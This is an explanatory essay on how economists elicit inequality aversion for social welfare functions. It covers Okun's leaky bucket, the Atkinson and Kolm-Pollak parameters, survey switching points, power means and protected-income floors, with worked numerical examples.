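# Eliciting inequality aversion for social welfare functions from human judgments

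## Social welfare functions and the leaky bucket

The leaky bucket is a thought experiment about how much income a society should give up to distribute it more equally. In *Equality and Efficiency*, Okun (1975) imagined a government carrying money from rich families to poor ones in a leaky bucket, and asked readers how much could leak out before they would stop supporting the transfer. Economists have since turned the question into a survey method. They use the leak a person will accept to compute that person's *inequality aversion*, which is how much total benefit he or she would give up for a more equal distribution. Inequality aversion is a parameter of a *social welfare function*, a rule that turns a list of individual benefits (incomes, years of healthy life, levels of well-being) into one score for the whole group.

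Okun, who had chaired President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers, used figures from 1974. The poorest fifth of American families had after-tax incomes averaging about $5,000, and the top 5 percent averaged about $45,000. Because the poor group had four times as many families, a tax of $4,000 on each rich family would in principle pay for a grant of $1,000 to each poor one. If 10 percent of the money leaks out in the transfer, each poor family gets $900. With a 50 percent leak it gets $500, and with a 99 percent leak it gets $10. Okun asked readers how large a leak they would accept and told them, "Your answer cannot be right or wrong." His own limit was 60 percent, according to The Incidental Economist's blog post *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment*.

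Reed College's *Arthur Okun and the "Leaky Bucket"*, a teaching case on the book, attributes the leak in real transfers to administrative costs, weaker incentives to work for both taxpayers and recipients, and lower saving and investment. How much actually leaks is an empirical question, and Equitable Growth's *Calculating the leak in Okun's bucket* describes one economist's attempt to answer it. Okun was asking about values, and a person can decide that losing half the money is acceptable without knowing how much is actually lost. He invented a case because real political choices are rarely so clear. In a passage that The Incidental Economist's *Equality vs. efficiency* reproduces, he points out that no legislator or voter can tell how much a proposed tax would add to equality or subtract from efficiency.

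Survey researchers ask the leaky-bucket question in steps. Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016), in *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, asked Americans whether they would take $1,000 from each household in the top 40 percent of incomes to give $1,000 to each household in the bottom 40 percent. Those who agreed were then asked whether they would still do so if each poorer household received only $750, then $500, $250 and finally $100. A judge's *tolerated leak* is the largest share that can be lost with the judge still finding the transfer at least as good as no transfer. Someone who accepts at $500 and refuses at $250 has a tolerated leak between 50 and 75 percent.

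### The basic concepts

Suppose Ruth has an income of $36,000 and Sam has $4,000, the same nine-to-one ratio as between Okun's two averages. One possible social welfare function adds the incomes, which gives a score of 40, in thousands. Another uses only the lower income, which gives a score of 4. If Ruth and Sam had $15,000 each instead, the total would fall to 30 and the lowest income would rise to 15, so the first function ranks this alternative lower and the second ranks it higher. Neither function's score would change if Ruth and Sam swapped incomes, and this symmetry is what makes a social welfare function impartial.

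The *transfer principle* applies when the bucket does not leak. Under this principle, any lossless transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement, provided it does not reverse their positions. Moving $5,000 from Ruth to Sam, for example, is an improvement that leaves them with $31,000 and $9,000. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, use a weaker version, which requires only that such a transfer not lower social welfare. The adding rule satisfies only the weaker version, because the total is $40,000 both before and after the transfer.

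The transfer principle doesn't apply once the bucket leaks, so the judge needs an exchange rate. The *equity weight* is the number of units of gain to the better-off person that count as much as one unit to the worse-off person. Suppose a judge, like Okun, stops at a 60 percent leak. For this judge, taking a dollar from Ruth and delivering 40 cents to Sam is as good as doing nothing. A dollar for Sam therefore counts as much as $2.50 for Ruth, which is an equity weight of 2.5. Weights can be much higher. Fleurbaey and Zambrano explain a commonly cited degree of inequality aversion by noting that it justifies taking $8 from someone to give $1 to a person half as rich, with the other $7 lost on the way. An equity weight describes small transfers from a given starting point, because the gap between the two people narrows as more money is transferred.

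A judge can also express the same attitude as a single income, the *equally distributed equivalent*. If everyone had this income, the result would be as good, in the judge's view, as the actual unequal distribution. Ruth and Sam's incomes of $36,000 and $4,000 average $20,000. A judge who thinks $16,000 each would be just as good is willing to give up a fifth of the average income to eliminate the inequality. The British economist Anthony Atkinson built his 1970 measure of inequality on this proportional gap. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) credits him with basing the measure on explicit value judgements, which he assigned to a hypothetical independent judge.

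For something harmful, the equivalent lies above the average. Cropper and colleagues described a state with two regions and asked people to choose between cleanup programmes that would leave different cancer risks. Someone who prefers risks of 7 and 7 to risks of 1 and 9, but prefers 1 and 9 to 8 and 8, has an equivalent between 7 and 8, which is above the average of 1 and 9, which is 5.

The two rules from the start of the example are the ends of a range. Under the total-only rule, the equally distributed equivalent of Ruth's and Sam's incomes is their average, $20,000, the tolerated leak is zero, and the equity weight is 1. Under the worst-off-only rule, the equivalent is Sam's $4,000. Any transfer that delivers something to Sam is then an improvement, however much leaks, as long as Ruth does not end up below Sam's starting income. No finite equity weight can describe this rule. Layard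 and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, follow the usual practice of naming the total-only rule after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and the worst-off-only rule after the philosopher John Rawls. The inequality-aversion parameter measures where a rule lies between these two ends.

What the parameter measures depends on whether inequality is treated as relative or absolute. Doubling both incomes, to $72,000 and $8,000, keeps the ratio between Ruth and Sam at nine but widens the gap from $32,000 to $64,000, so inequality rises only in absolute terms. Adding $10,000 to each instead leaves the gap unchanged but lowers the ratio to a little over three, so inequality falls only in relative terms. Priority for the worse-off depends on ratios in the Atkinson function, whose parameter is ε, and on absolute gaps in the Kolm-Pollak function, whose parameter is κ. The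 French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whose 1976 work Fleurbaey and Zambrano rank with Atkinson's as seminal, also proposed intermediate measures, as *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* records, though most researchers work with the relative kind. Kolm had published ideas similar to Atkinson's in a 1969 paper, but Atkinson learned of it only after a journal had accepted his own, according to a tribute by Aaberge et al. (2017).

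All these definitions assume that Ruth's and Sam's benefits can be measured on a common scale, which is easy to accept for dollars but much harder for well-being.

One way to pose the question is from behind a *veil of ignorance*, Rawls's phrase for choosing between social arrangements without knowing what position one will occupy. In the two-person case, a respondent picks between a world with incomes of $36,000 and $4,000 and a world with $16,000 each, and learns only afterwards whether she is Ruth or Sam. Since real respondents know their own position, researchers have to imitate the veil. Costa-Font and Cowell (2019), in *Incorporating Inequality Aversion in Health-Care Priority Setting*, describe a questionnaire that asks which of two societies would be better for one's grandchild, who could end up in any position. In one item, life expectancy runs from 40 to 80 with an average of 60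 in one society, and from 60 to 70 with an average of 65 in the other. That item involves no sacrifice, because the more equal society also has the higher average. The researchers vary the numbers across questions to find where people switch.

A choice behind the veil mixes two motives. A respondent may pick the equal world because she thinks it fairer, or because she is afraid of turning out to be Sam. The second motive is risk aversion, which has the same mathematical form as inequality aversion. In *Inequality aversion for climate policy*, Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2021) treat risk aversion as a fact about an individual's preferences and inequality aversion as a judgement about how to distribute things between people. Cropper and colleagues tried to separate the motives by asking their health-risk questions twice. They first told most respondents that they neither lived in the state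 nor knew anyone there, and later that they lived there but did not know in which region. The median answer was the same both times, which is mildly reassuring about using the veil. In focus groups, though, people differed a good deal in how much they thought about themselves.

### Money, priority and envy

People who would accept a leaky transfer may do so for quite different reasons, and discussions of inequality aversion often run these together.

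One reason is the belief that an extra thousand dollars changes little for Ruth and a great deal for Sam, which economists call the *diminishing marginal utility* of income. Suppose a person's well-being equals the square root of their income in thousands. Ruth then has a well-being of 6 and Sam of 2, for a total of 8. If each had $16,000, each would have a well-being of 4, and the total would again be 8. A judge who simply adds up well-being will therefore consider $16,000 each as good as the actual distribution. This judge does not care how well-being is distributed, but appears willing to sacrifice a fifth of average income for equality.

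Another judge might believe that a dollar does as much for Ruth as for Sam, so that well-being rises in proportion to income, but that a gain in well-being matters more, morally, when it goes to someone who has less of it. Philosophers call this second belief *prioritarianism*. If this judge scores a distribution by adding the square roots of people's well-being, the sums come out the same, and the equivalent is again $16,000. On a small transfer from Ruth to Sam, both judges tolerate a leak of up to two thirds. They would answer every question about income the same way. If one could somehow ask about a transfer of well-being, they would disagree, because the judge who only adds up well-being would tolerate no leak.

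This is why aversion estimated over income is hard to interpret. The single number from an income survey reflects both the respondent's beliefs about what money does for people and any priority for the worse-off. Economists interpret it differently. Layard and Oparina observe that the profession usually attributes the curvature to the diminishing value of money, which leaves the underlying social welfare function purely Benthamite. Del Campo and colleagues treat it as a normative parameter that governs how far a planner will trade total consumption for equality. The disagreement may do little harm when the question is purely about income, but it does harm when a number from an income survey is applied to life satisfaction or health, because the part that reflected the diminishing value of money does not apply to those outcomes.

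One also cannot simply add the two ingredients together. Suppose a judge accepts both square roots, one from income to well-being and one from well-being to moral importance. The first lowers the equivalent for Ruth and Sam from $20,000 to $16,000. The second lowers it by only about half as much, to about $13,900, because it applies to levels of well-being, which are already closer together than the incomes were. Kaplow (2003), in *Concavity of Utility, Concavity of Welfare, and Redistribution of Income*, argues that much of the literature wrongly treats the two as symmetric. He finds that the curvature of individual utility directly affects the value of redistribution, while the curvature of the social welfare function has a subtler effect that may be slight in some cases.

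Experimental economists use almost the same phrase for something else again: a player's dislike of unequal payoffs. In 1999 the standard model came from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. With two players, a player who receives x while the other receives y has the utility

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

where a is the player's dislike of being behind and b the dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that b is no larger than a, and that b is at least 0 and below 1. With b at 0.5, a player who is ahead is just indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. With a at 4, a player who is behind will pay a dollar of her own to destroy $1.25 of the other's. Behaviour of this sort helps explain why people in bargaining experiments turn down a low offer even though refusal leaves both sides with nothing.

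Fehr and Schmidt call such preferences self-centred because the player compares her own payoff with other people's and is indifferent to inequality among the others. A judge using a social welfare function may have no payoff at stake. An Atkinson or Kolm-Pollak score always rises when someone's income rises and nobody else's falls, so burning Ruth's money can never count as an improvement under these functions, although it can for a sufficiently envious player. Del Campo and colleagues set the Fehr-Schmidt literature aside as irrelevant to their subject, and its parameters cannot be substituted for ε or κ.

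### Who needs the number

Health systems face the trade-off between total benefit and equality whenever they choose between treatments. The standard evaluation adds up a programme's health effects without weights, so only the total matters. Costa-Font and Cowell report that evaluators apply equity weights only in exceptional cases. An agency that wanted to give more weight to a year of life for people in poor health would have to specify how much more. In income tax theory, a planner with higher inequality aversion accepts a larger loss of work effort in return for redistribution. Climate economists need an inequality aversion parameter to add up damages across rich and poor countries. Britain's original estimate of the social cost of carbon (the damage done by one more tonne of emissions) and an estimate by Germany's environment agency both used equity weights. According to Del Campo and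 colleagues, the choice of this parameter can matter as much as the much-discussed choice of discount rate.

More recently, designers of automated systems have faced the same problem. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) applies the Atkinson measure to A/B tests, where online companies compare two versions of a product. It elicits ε by asking decision makers how much of a total, such as the number of user sessions, they would give up to spread it more evenly. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose social welfare functions as a general way to build fairness into AI. In their main example, a bank's system sets loan amounts to maximise a social welfare function of the applicants' expected benefits. The system may then lend to a disadvantaged applicant despite a somewhat higher risk of default. The amount of extra risk it accepts depends on the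 social welfare function, which someone has to choose.

Besides asking people, economists have inferred the degree of inequality aversion from existing tax schedules by calculating what degree would make those schedules optimal. Del Campo and colleagues, who reviewed such studies together with survey experiments, concede that treating existing policies as a guide to what is good is a "heroic assumption", since it may only perpetuate bad policies. Layard and Oparina regard how much priority to give the worse off as an ethical question without a scientific answer. They make a more modest case for surveys, which is that political decision-makers ought to know what the public thinks.

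## From a tolerated leak to a parameter

Someone who accepts a 75 percent leak has expressed a view about one transfer between two people. To turn that view into a parameter, researchers assume a formula for the whole social welfare function and find the parameter value at which the transfer leaves the score unchanged. The two usual formulas have the same structure. Each applies a function f to every person's level of benefit y and adds up the results. Fleurbaey and Zambrano define the two families by their choice of f:

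Atkinson: f(y) = y^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or f(y) = ln y when ε = 1

Kolm-Pollak: f(y) = −exp(−κ·y)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse, the exponential function. When its parameter (ε or κ) is above zero, each curve rises more slowly as y increases, so an extra unit of benefit adds less to the score the more a person already has. The parameter sets how fast the curve flattens.

The scores have no natural unit, so researchers convert them into the equally distributed equivalent, E. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial for health economists, give both versions, where n is the number of people and Σ stands for the sum over all of them:

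Atkinson: E = [ (1/n) · Σ y^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε))

Kolm-Pollak: E = −(1/κ) · ln[ (1/n) · Σ exp(−κ·y) ]

The square-root rule from the previous section, which made Ruth's $36,000 and Sam's $4,000 as good as $16,000 each, is the Atkinson function with ε = 0.5. At ε = 1, the Atkinson equivalent is the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their levels. Because the parameters are hard to interpret on their own scale, Asaria and colleagues suggest looking at the average minus E, which is the amount given up per person.

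### The weight and the leak

How much one more euro adds to the score depends on the slope of f at the income of the person who receives it. The slope is y^(−ε) for Atkinson and κ·exp(−κ·y) for Kolm-Pollak. Dividing the slope at the poorer person's level by the slope at the richer person's level gives the equity weight:

Atkinson: weight = (rich level / poor level)^ε

Kolm-Pollak: weight = exp(κ × (rich level − poor level))

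Now take one euro from the richer person and let a share L leak away, so that 1 − L arrives. The judge is indifferent when the gain, multiplied by the weight, equals the loss. That happens when weight × (1 − L) = 1, so a tolerated leak of L implies a weight of 1/(1 − L). Setting this equal to each of the two expressions above and taking logarithms gives the parameters:

ε = −ln(1 − L) / ln(rich level / poor level)

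κ = −ln(1 − L) / (rich level − poor level)

In *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, Creedy (2021) derives the Atkinson version by the same route. In his example, a judge takes a dollar from one person to give to another with half the income. The judge tolerates a leak of up to 50 cents if ε is 1, but only 13 cents if ε is 0.2. Fleurbaey and Zambrano's example of taking $8 to deliver $1 to someone half as rich corresponds to ε = 3, because 2³ = 8.

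Suppose Ruth now has €3,300 a month and Sam €800, and a judge tolerates a leak of at most 75 percent. These figures come from a Finnish survey question in *Leaky Bucket in the Real World* (Pirttilä and Uusitalo, 2007). The judge gives a euro to Sam 1/0.25, or 4, times the weight of a euro to Ruth. Ruth's income is 4.125 times Sam's, so ε is ln 4 divided by ln 4.125, or about 0.98. The gap between their incomes is €2,500, so κ is ln 4 divided by 2,500, or about 0.00055 per euro.

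With κ at 0.00055, the value of an extra euro halves with about every €1,250 of additional income. Ruth's income is about €2,500 higher than Sam's, so her extra euro counts about a quarter as much as his. In the Atkinson function, the decline depends on proportional changes in income. With ε at 0.98, the value of an extra euro falls by almost half each time income doubles.

One can infer little about ε from the leak alone without knowing the ratio of the two people's incomes. A 75 percent leak implies an ε of 2 if one person has twice the other's income, but 0.98 for Ruth and Sam. Okun's own limit of 60 percent was for families whose average incomes stood at nine to one, and it implies an ε of only about 0.42. At high leaks, small differences in the leak also correspond to large differences in ε. Of every €100 taken from Ruth, a judge with an ε of 1 needs about €24 to reach Sam, a judge with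 an ε of 2 needs about €6, and a judge with an ε of 3 needs about €1.40. A respondent would have to distinguish between a leak of 94 percent and one of 98.6 percent to reveal whether their ε is 2 or 3.

### Relative and absolute invariance

The two parameters describe the same answer equally well but give different results when the incomes change. The table shows this for two changes to the incomes, using the values of ε and κ just calculated. "Given up" is the average income minus the equally distributed equivalent.

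| Sam and Ruth have | Atkinson weight (tolerated leak) | Kolm-Pollak weight (tolerated leak) | Given up per person, Atkinson | Given up per person, Kolm-Pollak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €800 and €3,300 | 4 (75%) | 4 (75%) | €416 | €402 |
| Both doubled: €1,600 and €6,600 | 4 (75%) | 16 (94%) | €833 | €1,359 |
| €2,500 added to both: €3,300 and €5,800 | 1.7 (42%) | 4 (75%) | €171 | €402 |

Doubling both incomes keeps their ratio the same but widens the gap to €5,000. That is four halving steps instead of two, so the Kolm-Pollak weight rises from 4 to 16. Adding €2,500 to each income keeps the gap the same but reduces the ratio to about 1.76, which lowers the Atkinson weight. Economists call the Atkinson function *scale-invariant* because multiplying everyone's income by the same number never changes its ranking of two distributions. The Kolm-Pollak function is *translation-invariant* because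 adding the same amount to everyone's income never changes its ranking. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* calls the relative concept of inequality "rightist", the absolute one "leftist", and Kolm's intermediate measures "centrist".

The judge's answer of 75 percent cannot show which family is right, because any tolerated leak between zero and 100 percent yields one value of ε and one value of κ that both reproduce it exactly. A second question to the same judge can separate the families only if it uses different incomes. If Sam has €3,300 and Ruth €5,800, a judge who thinks in ratios will now want about 58 cents of each euro to arrive, while a judge who thinks in absolute gaps will still accept 25 cents. The doubled incomes would also separate the families, but less clearly, because the predicted leaks of 75 and 94 percent are closer together.

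The second answer may fit neither family. A judge who tolerates a leak of 85 percent at the doubled incomes lies between the two, as Kolm's intermediate measures do. Another judge might say that nobody on €1,600 a month is poor, and tolerate a smaller leak than at the original incomes. Both families rule out that answer for anyone averse to inequality, because doubling incomes does not change the Atkinson weight and raises the Kolm-Pollak weight.

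Many surveys never ask a second question of this kind. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026) state in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* that their method cannot identify which function best describes a respondent, so researchers must assume one in advance. Their paper gives an ε and a κ for each pattern of answers.

### Units

Because ε depends on a ratio, it has no unit and is the same whether one measures incomes in euros or cents. κ is measured per unit of benefit, so a published κ can't be interpreted without its unit. The judge's κ of 0.00055 per euro becomes 0.0000055 per euro cent, and it can't be applied to years of life.

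Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, avoid this by letting users choose a unit-free number and multiplying it by a factor to get κ. The factor is the sum of everyone's levels divided by the sum of the squared levels. They also call the unit-free number ε and regard it as consistent with Atkinson's parameter, but the two are not interchangeable. For Ruth and Sam, the factor is about 0.00036, so the judge's κ corresponds to a unit-free value of about 1.56, while the same answer gives an Atkinson ε of 0.98.

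A second trap in this conversion is recalculating the factor when incomes change. If both incomes double, the recalculated factor halves, and κ halves with it. Because the gap has doubled, the weight stays at 4, and a function chosen for its concern with absolute gaps now behaves like a relative one. To keep the absolute property, one has to calculate the factor once and keep it fixed. Horton and colleagues hold it constant during each optimisation, mainly because that makes the problem much easier to solve.

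Their application also shows a practical advantage of the Kolm-Pollak function. They choose sites for supermarkets and polling places, and the quantity they distribute is the distance people have to travel, which is a burden. The function can handle a burden if the sign of its parameter is reversed, which puts the equivalent above the average distance. The Atkinson function doesn't allow this, because it needs positive amounts of something good. When its parameter ε is 1 or more, a single person with nothing also reduces the equivalent to zero, whatever everyone else has.

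### When the transfer is large

The weight formulas hold only for small transfers, but this hardly matters for the Finnish question. Taking €100 from Ruth and giving €25 to Sam leaves them with €3,200 and €825. The product of their incomes is 2,640,000 before and after the transfer, so their geometric mean doesn't change. A judge who is indifferent to this transfer therefore has an ε of exactly 1, compared with the 0.98 given by the small-transfer formula.

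The difference becomes serious with bigger transfers. Suppose ε is 2 and one person has €2,000 and the other €1,000. The judge tolerates a leak of 75 percent on the first cent, but the tolerated leak falls with each further cent as the two incomes converge. For a transfer that makes the incomes equal, the leak is only 50 percent. The equally distributed equivalent is €1,333, so the judge is indifferent to the richer person losing €667 and the poorer one gaining €333. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that people may balk at ε = 2 when it is described by the 75 percent leak but find it quite reasonable when it is described by the 50 percent leak.

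Health surveys usually ask about large changes. In Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, respondents compared two government programmes by their effect on the number of years the richest and poorest fifths of the population could expect to live in full health. Programme A would bring the richest fifth to 81 years and the poorest to 65. Programme B would bring the richest to 77, and the figure for the poorest varied from question to question. Suppose a respondent is indifferent when programme B brings the poorest fifth to 65.5 years. The Atkinson equivalents of the two programmes must then be equal, which requires

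81^(1−ε) + 65^(1−ε) = 77^(1−ε) + 65.5^(1−ε)

ε appears in the exponent of all four terms and can't be isolated algebraically, so a computer has to search for it. At ε = 0 the equivalents are the averages, 73 years for programme A and 71.25 for programme B. At ε = 5 programme A is still higher, at 70.9 years against 70.1. At ε = 15 programme B is higher, at 68.3 years against 68.1. The two are therefore equal somewhere between 5 and 15, and narrowing the interval gives an ε of about 10.95. At that value both programmes are as good as 68.95 years for everyone. The same search with the Kolm-Pollak equivalents gives a κ of about 0.15 per year.

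Programme B gives the richest fifth four years less than programme A and the poorest fifth half a year more, which is a leak of 87.5 percent. With this leak and levels of 81 and 65, the small-transfer formula gives an ε of about 9.4 and a κ of about 0.13. Both are too low because the formula treats the apparent weight of 8 over the whole change as if it applied at the start. With ε at 10.95, the equity weight falls from about 11 at programme A's levels to about 6 at programme B's.

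### Switching points

Few people could say unprompted that they become indifferent at 65.5 years, so researchers infer that point from a list of choices. In the Dutch study by Robson and colleagues, programme A gives the better-off group 81 years and the worse-off group 65 in all seven questions. Programme B always gives the better-off group 77 years, but the worse-off group's years fall one at a time from 70 to 64. Respondents choose A, B or "equally good" each time. Most start with B and switch to A once B's benefit to the worse-off group no longer seems worth the four years the better-off group loses.

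The point at which they move is the *switching point*. If a respondent answers "equally good" when B offers 66 years, the researchers use 66. If the respondent chooses B at 66 and A at 65, the point of indifference lies somewhere in between, and they take the midpoint, 65.5. Seven questions with whole-year steps therefore produce a short list of possible parameters. These are the ones for people who are neutral about inequality or averse to it, with the weights calculated at the groups' starting levels of 74 and 62 years:

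| Worse-off group's level in B at indifference | How the respondent showed it | ε | κ per year | Atkinson weight | Kolm-Pollak weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | "Equally good" at 69 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 68.5 | Switch between 69 and 68 | 0.79 | 0.011 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 68 | "Equally good" at 68 | 1.67 | 0.023 | 1.34 | 1.32 |
| 67.5 | Switch between 68 and 67 | 2.67 | 0.037 | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| 67 | "Equally good" at 67 | 3.86 | 0.053 | 1.98 | 1.90 |
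| 66.5 | Switch between 67 and 66 | 5.36 | 0.074 | 2.58 | 2.44 |
| 66 | "Equally good" at 66 | 7.43 | 0.103 | 3.72 | 3.45 |
| 65.5 | Switch between 66 and 65 | 10.95 | 0.152 | 6.94 | 6.22 |
| 65 | "Equally good" at 65 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Respondents who want to favour the better-off group can get one of three negative values. Someone who still prefers B when it leaves the worse-off group at 65 years, no better off than under A, gets no value, because B then only takes four years from the better-off group.

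The survey cannot assign anyone an ε of 6 or 9. It assigns 5.36 to every respondent who switched between 67 and 66 years, though their true ε could be anywhere from 3.86 to 7.43. The interval around 10.95 is much wider, starting at 7.43 with no upper limit. If a respondent in that interval would be indifferent at 65.25 years, their true ε is about 14.5, and at 65.1 years it is about 19. Taking the midpoint is sensible for years but close to arbitrary for ε at this end of the scale, because a half-year difference in the switching point adds less than 1 to ε near the top of the table and 3.5 near the bottom.

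Steps this coarse can make an estimate look more precise than it is. In the English survey, which used the same sort of list, Robson and colleagues reported a median ε of 10.95 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.95 to 10.95. They drew 2,000 new samples from their data and recalculated the median each time, and it stayed in the same category often enough to give an interval of zero width. The interval reflects the chance of drawing different respondents, but not the width of the category, in which the typical respondent's ε could be anywhere between 7.43 and infinity. The researchers reported a median because some respondents have an infinite ε, which makes an average meaningless.

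A list of leaks has the same limitation. If the incomes are Ruth's and Sam's, a respondent to Cropper and colleagues' survey whose tolerated leak lay between 50 and 75 percent could have an ε anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98. More closely spaced questions would narrow the range but would make the questionnaire longer and more tedious.

### Power means

Computer scientists often use the Atkinson function under another name. The *power mean* of a list of numbers raises each one to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. This is the formula for the Atkinson equivalent with

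p = 1 − ε

and Creedy accordingly describes that equivalent as a power mean of order 1 − ε. The scale runs in the opposite direction, so more aversion to inequality means a lower p. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, list the landmarks. At p = 1 the mean is the ordinary average, which is utilitarian welfare (ε = 0). At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, known as *Nash welfare* (ε = 1). As p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest level in the list, which is egalitarian welfare. The judge of Ruth's and Sam's incomes has a p of about 0.02, almost exactly Nash welfare, while the health respondent with an ε of 10.95 has a p of about −9.95.

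Values of p above 1 correspond to a negative ε and favour the better-off. *Optimal Voting* (2026) measures the quality of election outcomes with power means. It includes, mainly for completeness, the extreme case in which only the happiest voter counts. Cousins (2021) proves in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that the transfer principle requires p to be at most 1.

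Cousins also derives the power mean from a set of axioms and concludes that it is "effectively the only reasonable family" of such functions. Most of the axioms are hard to object to, such as that the score should rise when someone gains and should not depend on which person has which level. But one axiom requires that if one distribution is better than another, it stays better when everyone's level in both is multiplied by the same number. This is the relative view of inequality, and a Kolm-Pollak judge rejects it. With a κ of 0.00055, such a judge will refuse to take €100 from Ruth to give Sam €20. If every figure is doubled, the same judge will agree to take €200 from someone with €6,600 to give €40 to someone with €1,600. The proof is sound, but it excludes the Kolm-Pollak family by assumption, and a respondent whose tolerated leak stays at 75 percent when both incomes rise by €2,500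 has given an answer that conflicts with that assumption.

Pardeshi and colleagues treat elicitation as a machine-learning problem. Their algorithm takes pairs of options, each with a known benefit for every person, and a policy maker's choice from each pair. It then searches for the p that best fits those choices. They prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people when everyone counts equally, and slightly faster than the number of people when the algorithm must also learn how much each person counts. The algorithm searches only power means, so it would return some value of p even for a policy maker who cared about absolute gaps.

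## What the parameter implies beyond the question asked

Respondents answer questions about modest transfers, but a fitted ε or κ implies a ranking of every possible distribution, including many that no survey has asked about. It also determines how much one person may lose so that others can gain. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider the extreme case, asking how much a judge could justifiably take from one person if this allowed another person's income to rise without limit.

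### Protected income

Suppose Ruth and Sam each have €2,000 a month, and a policy would raise Ruth's income and lower Sam's. A judge with an ε of 2 gives each income y a score of −1/y, so their combined score starts at −0.001. The policy is acceptable as long as the combined score does not fall below that. If Ruth's income doubles to €4,000, Sam's can fall to €1,333. If hers rises to €20,000, his can fall to €1,053, and if hers rises to €200,000, his can fall to €1,005. Ruth's score gets closer to zero as she gets richer but never reaches it, so Sam's score can't fall below −0.001, which is his score at €1,000. No gain to Ruth can therefore justify lowering Sam's income below €1,000. Fleurbaey and Zambrano call this level Sam's *protected income*.

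The same reasoning works for any ε above 1. In the limit Ruth's part of the score vanishes, and Sam's part must equal the two original parts together:

floor^(1−ε) = 2 × y^(1−ε)

floor = y × 2^(−1/(ε−1))

The floor is a quarter of Sam's income at ε = 1.5, half at ε = 2 and about 71 percent at ε = 3. At ε = 10.95, the median in the English health survey, it is 93 percent. A judge with that ε would not let someone with 70 years of healthy life ahead lose more than about 4.7 years, even if the loss allowed another person to live forever.

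At an ε of 1 or less, there is no floor under Sam's income, because Ruth's part of the score can grow without limit. A judge with an ε of exactly 1 would let Sam's income fall to a tenth if Ruth's rose tenfold. Below 1, a finite gain for Ruth can make up for Sam losing everything. Okun's 60 percent limit implied an ε of about 0.42, at which a judge would take Sam's entire income to raise Ruth's to 3.3 times its starting level. Fleurbaey and Zambrano note that values of 0.5 and 1 are common in applied work. They find it hard to defend giving up all of one person's income for the sake of a billionaire, and conclude that ε must be above 1. But an ε just above 1 still gives Sam little protection, since at 1.1 his floor is only a tenth of one percent of his starting income.

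Under the Kolm-Pollak function the floor is a fixed amount below the starting income, and the largest loss a judge can justify is

ln 2 / κ

For the judge of the Finnish question, whose κ was 0.00055 per euro, this comes to €1,250. Someone with €5,000 is protected from falling below €3,750, but someone with €1,250 or less can lose everything. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this a serious disadvantage of the Kolm-Pollak family. A higher κ shrinks the unprotected range but never eliminates it.

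They are not fully satisfied with the Atkinson function either, because it protects the same share of a low income as of a high one. They propose a new family of functions that starts from a minimum income and protects a larger share of incomes closer to that minimum. With a minimum of €500, for example, one member of this family protects €632 of an €800 income (79 percent), €1,000 of €2,000 (50 percent) and €2,000 of €8,000 (25 percent).

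If the starting incomes are unequal, y in the formula becomes their equally distributed equivalent. If Sam has €800, Ruth has €3,300 and ε is 2, the floor for each is €644, which is 80 percent of Sam's income but 20 percent of Ruth's.

### Protection against larger numbers

Protection weakens when more people stand to gain. If n people gain without limit, the loser's part of the score must equal n + 1 original parts, so n + 1 replaces 2 in both formulas:

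Atkinson: floor = y × (n + 1)^(−1/(ε−1))

Kolm-Pollak: largest loss = ln(n + 1) / κ

| People who gain | Floor at ε = 1.5 | Floor at ε = 2 | Floor at ε = 3 | Floor at ε = 10.95 | Largest loss at κ = 0.00055 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 71% | 93% | €1,250 |
| 9 | 1% | 10% | 32% | 79% | €4,150 |
| 99 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% | €8,300 |
| 999,999 | almost nothing | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 25% | €24,900 |

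An ε of 2 seems to protect a worse-off person when their loss is weighed against one better-off person's gain. In a country of a million people, it gives them almost no protection, because small gains to many better-off people can together outweigh a large loss to one worse-off person.

The gains need not be large, either. Suppose one person has €1,000 a month and many others have €5,000. With an ε of 2, an extra euro for each of about 25,000 of the better-off people is enough to justify halving the poor person's income. One might want to rule out all trades in which tiny gains to enough well-off people outweigh a much larger loss to the worst-off. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) proves that this requires the worst-off-only rule, provided that the ranking of two distributions stays the same when every person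 in both is copied equally often. But under that rule, a tiny gain to the worst-off person justifies a substantial sacrifice by any number of others. No choice of ε or κ avoids both problems.

### Small differences and extreme verdicts

Fleurbaey and Zambrano welcome a floor because it protects people, but the philosophers Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, see it as a possible sign of a problem.

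In one example, two people both have a well-being of 100, and a policy would raise one to 101 and lower the other to 99.05. Refusing the policy seems reasonable, because the total would rise by only 0.05 and the two would no longer be equal. But a judge who uses an Atkinson function and refuses this policy must also refuse any policy that cuts half the population to 80 percent of their well-being, however much the other half would gain. The first refusal requires an ε of at least 5.3, and at that value the formula for protected income rules out even cuts to just below about 85 percent.

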